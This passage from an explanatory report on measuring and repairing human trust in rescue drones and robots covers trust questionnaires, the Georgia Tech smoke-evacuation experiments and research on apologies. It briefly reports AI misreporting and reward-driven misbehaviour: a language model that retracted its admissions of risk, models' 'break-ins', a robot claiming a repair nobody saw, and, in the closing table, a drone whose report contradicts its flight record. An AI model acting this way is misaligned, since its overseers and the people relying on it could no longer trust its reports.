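Jian and colleagues also treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so researchers often reverse the distrust ratings and average them with the trust ratings. Suppose an operator is confident in the system but also convinced that it deceives people, and gives both statements quoted above a 7. Reversing the distrust rating turns it into a 1, and the average is 4. An operator with no opinion, who answers 4 twice, gets the same score. The first operator may have noticed something important, which the average would hide. The Army Research Laboratory (2024) reanalyzed existing data on trust in machines with trust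 and distrust as two factors, and any unit that uses the questionnaire should likewise report two scores.

An analysis published in *Human Factors* the same year raises a bigger problem. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* used data from earlier experiments to compare the Jian questionnaire with one that Chancey and colleagues adapted in 2017 to fit Lee and See's three bases of trust. Performance, process and purpose came out as distinct factors in the Chancey questionnaire, and trust and distrust as distinct factors in the Jian one. The two questionnaires were only weakly related. Both are supposed to measure trust in automation, yet a person's score on one is a poor guide to their score on the other. (If the correlation between two scales were 0.3, for example, one would account for only 9% of the variation in the other.)

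Two studies can report different effects of a display on trust and both be correct, if they measured different things and called them both trust. If a result found with the Jian questionnaire doesn't appear with the Chancey questionnaire, that isn't a failed replication, and an average across studies that used different scales has no clear meaning. Even studies that name the same questionnaire may not be comparable. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025) warns that researchers can easily invalidate a tested survey by altering parts of it. A claim that one drone "scored higher on trust" than another is useful to a buyer only if similar crews answered identically worded questions.

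After a failure, Malle and Ullman's questionnaire, which scores performance trust and moral trust separately, is more useful than one that gives a single total. If the drone has missed someone, the unit needs to know whether the crew now doubts the drone's ability to spot people or its makers' honesty. The Jian questionnaire mixes statements about reliability with statements about integrity, so two crews with different doubts could get the same total. All of these questionnaires are too long for tracking trust over time. Ficke and colleagues point out that a survey during a search and rescue mission would take time from the rescue.

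A single question is quicker and can detect a change in trust within minutes. Critics object that people interpret "How much do you trust it?" differently. Asking how many of the drone's next 100 reports will be right avoids most of that objection. It doesn't cover the drone's goals, though, so the unit has to ask about those separately.

### Accepting, checking and overriding

Software can record how often people accept a machine's reports without interrupting anyone, but the total means little unless correct and wrong reports are counted separately. Suppose 80 of 100 reports are correct, and two leaders each accept 90. The first accepts 72 correct reports and 18 wrong ones, nine in ten of each, as a leader choosing at random would. The second accepts 79 correct reports and 11 wrong ones. Only the second shows some ability to tell correct reports from wrong ones. The quiz study's figures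 for over-reliance and under-reliance separated right from wrong answers in this way.

Override counts also need a standard, because ten overrides show good judgment if the machine needed correcting ten times. Ficke and colleagues describe a 2007 study that simulated a military escort, in which people could take over from an automated teammate when an enemy came too close. The researchers counted frequent overrides as a sign of undertrust and rare ones as a sign of overtrust. The counts correlated with what people reported, but they don't show whether the overrides were needed. In one of the studies that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed, people searched images for dangerous vehicles and could delegate images to an automated aid. The researchers knew the aid's reliability and how they would score speed and accuracy, so they could calculate the ideal number to delegate. In one condition,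 delegating 18 images counted as overtrust and delegating 10 as undertrust.

Workload or orders may explain a leader's behavior better than trust does, so it makes sense to log when the leader accepts, checks or overrides the machine's output, then ask about a few surprising cases. Measuring brain activity or eye movements avoids interrupting the leader, but it is expensive, and according to Ficke and colleagues, most studies of where people look have found links with performance and not with trust.

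### Following a robot through smoke

People sometimes behave very differently with a machine in a corridor than with one on a screen. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) invited volunteers to Georgia Tech to follow a robot to a meeting room, where they would fill in a survey and read an article. The researchers did not tell them about an emergency. The robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it, according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016).

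For 13 of the first 26 people, the robot went straight to the room. For the other 13, it took a roundabout route and made mistakes, such as entering the wrong room and circling there. Once each person was in the meeting room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the person opened the door, the robot, now brightly lit, was pointing to an exit at the back of the building. All 26 people followed the robot, although exit signs marked the way they had come in.

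The researchers then tried worse failures on 16 more people. For some, the robot broke down on the way to the room and an experimenter told them so. Wagner, one of the researchers, writes in the slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that the robot gave six people wrong directions during the emergency itself, toward a dark room with furniture in the way. Robinette told R&D World that of all 42 people, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Since the first 26 all followed it, 11 of the later 16 must have too.

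These numbers are small, so even if 21% of people would refuse to follow a robot that had led them astray, there would be about a 5% chance that all 13 would follow. A later experiment with 112 people, reported in *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), makes a fluke less likely. After a smoke alarm, a robot offered to lead them to a more distant, less familiar exit, and about 95% followed.

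What makes the 2016 result striking is the contrast with the same group's earlier simulations, in which people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Researchers have suggested several reasons for the difference:

- **Authority.** The Georgia Tech team thinks that the robot may have become an authority figure under the pressure of time.
- **Danger.** *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that feeling in danger makes people more likely to overtrust a machine, perhaps because they shift responsibility onto it.
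- **No danger.** People may have guessed that the fire was fake. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers considered this, and also that people followed out of politeness or because they thought the experiment required it.
- **Youth.** Most of the volunteers were students, who may trust technology more than other people do.

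The evidence favors the third explanation over the second as the main one. According to Wagner's slides, people gave the emergency low scores for realism, and few noticed the exit sign, because they were looking at the robot. If so, many never weighed the robot against the sign. Following the robot was also more reasonable than it sounds, because the hallway they had come in by was full of smoke, and a robot that can't find a meeting room might still know where the exits are. The clearest overtrust was in the dark room variant, where most people did not go back the way they had come, but it had only six participants.

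The experiment is therefore good evidence that people will rely on a robot after seeing it fail, but weaker evidence of what they believed, although Wagner reports that they said they trusted it. In another experiment described in the slides, what people said differed more clearly from what they did. A robot asked students to let it into a locked dormitory. Fifteen of them later said they had thought it might be carrying a bomb, but 13 of those 15 let it in anyway, so a questionnaire would have recorded serious distrust in people who did what the robot asked.

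Wagner (2021) argues in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that people in an emergency tend to react to a robot without considering how well it has performed, so researchers have to confirm simulation results with physical robots. A rescue leader who says in the classroom that they would ignore a dusty drone has therefore given only weak evidence of what they would do in an emergency. The unit should run an exercise with smoke, noise and too little time, have the drone make an obvious mistake early, and see whether the crew checks its later reports.

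### Apologies and denials

What a trustee says after a failure can affect how much trust returns. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004), 200 business students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. Each student watched a video of a job interview in which the recruiter mentioned an accusation from the applicant's last employer that she had filed a tax return understating a client's income. In half of the videos, she had allegedly done so because she knew the tax code poorly (a failure of competence), and in the other half, she had allegedly done it on purpose (a failure of integrity). She either apologized and promised that it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics. The recruiter had no proof either way.

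An apology generally worked better for the failure of competence, and a denial worked better for the failure of integrity. This pattern was strong in how honest the students thought she was, where it accounted for about 19% of the variation, but weak in whether they would hire her (4%) and how much responsibility they would give her (2%). It did not appear in their ratings of her competence or their general willingness to be vulnerable to her.

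Kim and colleagues explain the pattern by what people infer from a single act. People still see a player who has hit one home run as a home run hitter after he strikes out, because they think a bad player could not have hit it. But they see anyone who has embezzled once as an embezzler, because they think an honest person would never do it. Admitting to a failure of competence therefore does little damage to trust, and the promise to do better is believable. Admitting to a failure of integrity convinces people that the person is dishonest, and later good behavior does little to change their minds, since dishonest people also behave well when it suits them.

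This is not a reason to lie, because the truth may come out. In a second experiment, the students also learned whether the applicant was guilty. If she was guilty, they trusted her more when she had apologized than when she had denied wrongdoing. If she was innocent, they trusted her more when she had denied it. A company runs the same risk when it explains a failure too early, as Anthropic did with the first account of its models' break-ins, which it later withdrew. If people judge companies as the students judged the applicant, a reassuring account that turns out to be wrong does more harm than a delay.

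### When a robot apologizes

A single failure of competence can reveal more about a drone than about a person. People forgive a colleague's mistake because the colleague may have had a bad day, but a drone that misses an arm under plaster will probably miss the next one too, until someone changes its software. A failure of intention, however, may be easier to correct in a machine. Engineers can sometimes retrain a drone by changing its reward, which nobody can do with an embezzler. The drone's old conduct is then less relevant, but its new conduct still needs testing.

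Robots can still win back people's reliance with words. In online simulations described in Wagner's slides, a robot took a roundabout route to a meeting room, and people then had to decide whether to follow it in an emergency. Depending on the version, the robot promised to be a better guide, apologized, blamed its programmers for giving it the wrong map, or apologized and added, "I had trouble seeing the room, but I fixed my camera."

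Apologies and promises restored trust mainly when the robot made them at the time of the emergency rather than straight after its mistake. In one comparison, trust was about 23% with an early message and about 70% with a late one. Messages that appeared too briefly had no effect. Wagner leaves open whether people forget the early apology or the mistake itself. The result also comes from the kind of simulation that failed to predict what people did in the smoke-filled hallway, where everyone followed the roundabout robot without an apology.

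The robot's claim about its camera is troubling because people saw no evidence of a repair. Wischnewski and colleagues call trust "unwarranted" when it rises because of something unrelated to reliability, such as a machine's human-like appearance. Trust that rises because of an apology with no repair behind it belongs in the same category. Language models can produce such apologies very easily. Claude Mythos 5 took back its admissions of risk so often that an apology from it would be poor evidence of what it will do next.

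Wischnewski and colleagues also report that Esterwood and Robert tested several repair strategies with robots and found that they had different effects on how people rated performance, process and purpose. Few other studies measure these three separately. A single trust score may therefore return to its old level after an apology because people think better of the machine's purpose, even though they still doubt, perhaps correctly, that it can do the job.

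Accurate information is a safer way to repair trust than an apology. In another study in the review, researchers told people what an automated car could and could not do. Trust rose for both a more capable car and a less capable one, and accidents fell with the less capable one. The fall in accidents is the better sign that the information helped, because a rise in trust alone could have been overtrust.

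Sometimes the repair has to lower trust. In the study by Robinette and colleagues, only mistakes the robot made during the emergency stopped people from following it. A warning in the morning briefing may have as little effect as an early apology. If the drone's camera is dirty, the leader needs to hear about it when deciding whether to skip the room.

### Matching the response to the failure

The unit has to find out what failed before anyone apologizes or retrains the drone, since any of three causes could lead to the same missed survivor. If the crew's trust fell although the drone was working as well as ever, the crew needs to see the drone's record, and the drone needs no repair. Otherwise, engineers should fix the fault, the unit should test the drone in the conditions where it failed, and the crew should watch those tests, especially if they have stopped using the drone. The unit can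 then ask the crew again how many of the drone's reports they expect to be right, and compare their answer with what they do in the next exercise.

| What failed | How it shows | Response that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The drone leaves a faint heat signal to visit the next room, or its flight record contradicts its report. It fails most when speed and care call for different actions. | Stop relying on any report that nobody can check. Have the makers disclose what they rewarded, and change it. Test the drone in exercises the makers have not seen. Do not accept an apology or explanation from the machine as evidence. |
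| Knowledge | The drone searches properly but makes the same kind of mistake under the same conditions, such as missing people under plaster. | Keep using it where its record is good, and send people or dogs elsewhere. The makers should admit the fault, retrain the drone and publish the new results for the conditions where it failed. |
| Self-assessment | The success rate is as expected, but the drone is as confident in its wrong reports as in its right ones, or gives no warning when dust covers the camera. | Ignore its stated confidence and use its measured success rate. If the numbers are only too high, correct them against the record. If they don't separate right from wrong, spot-check confident reports until engineers have added a warning and the unit has tested it. |
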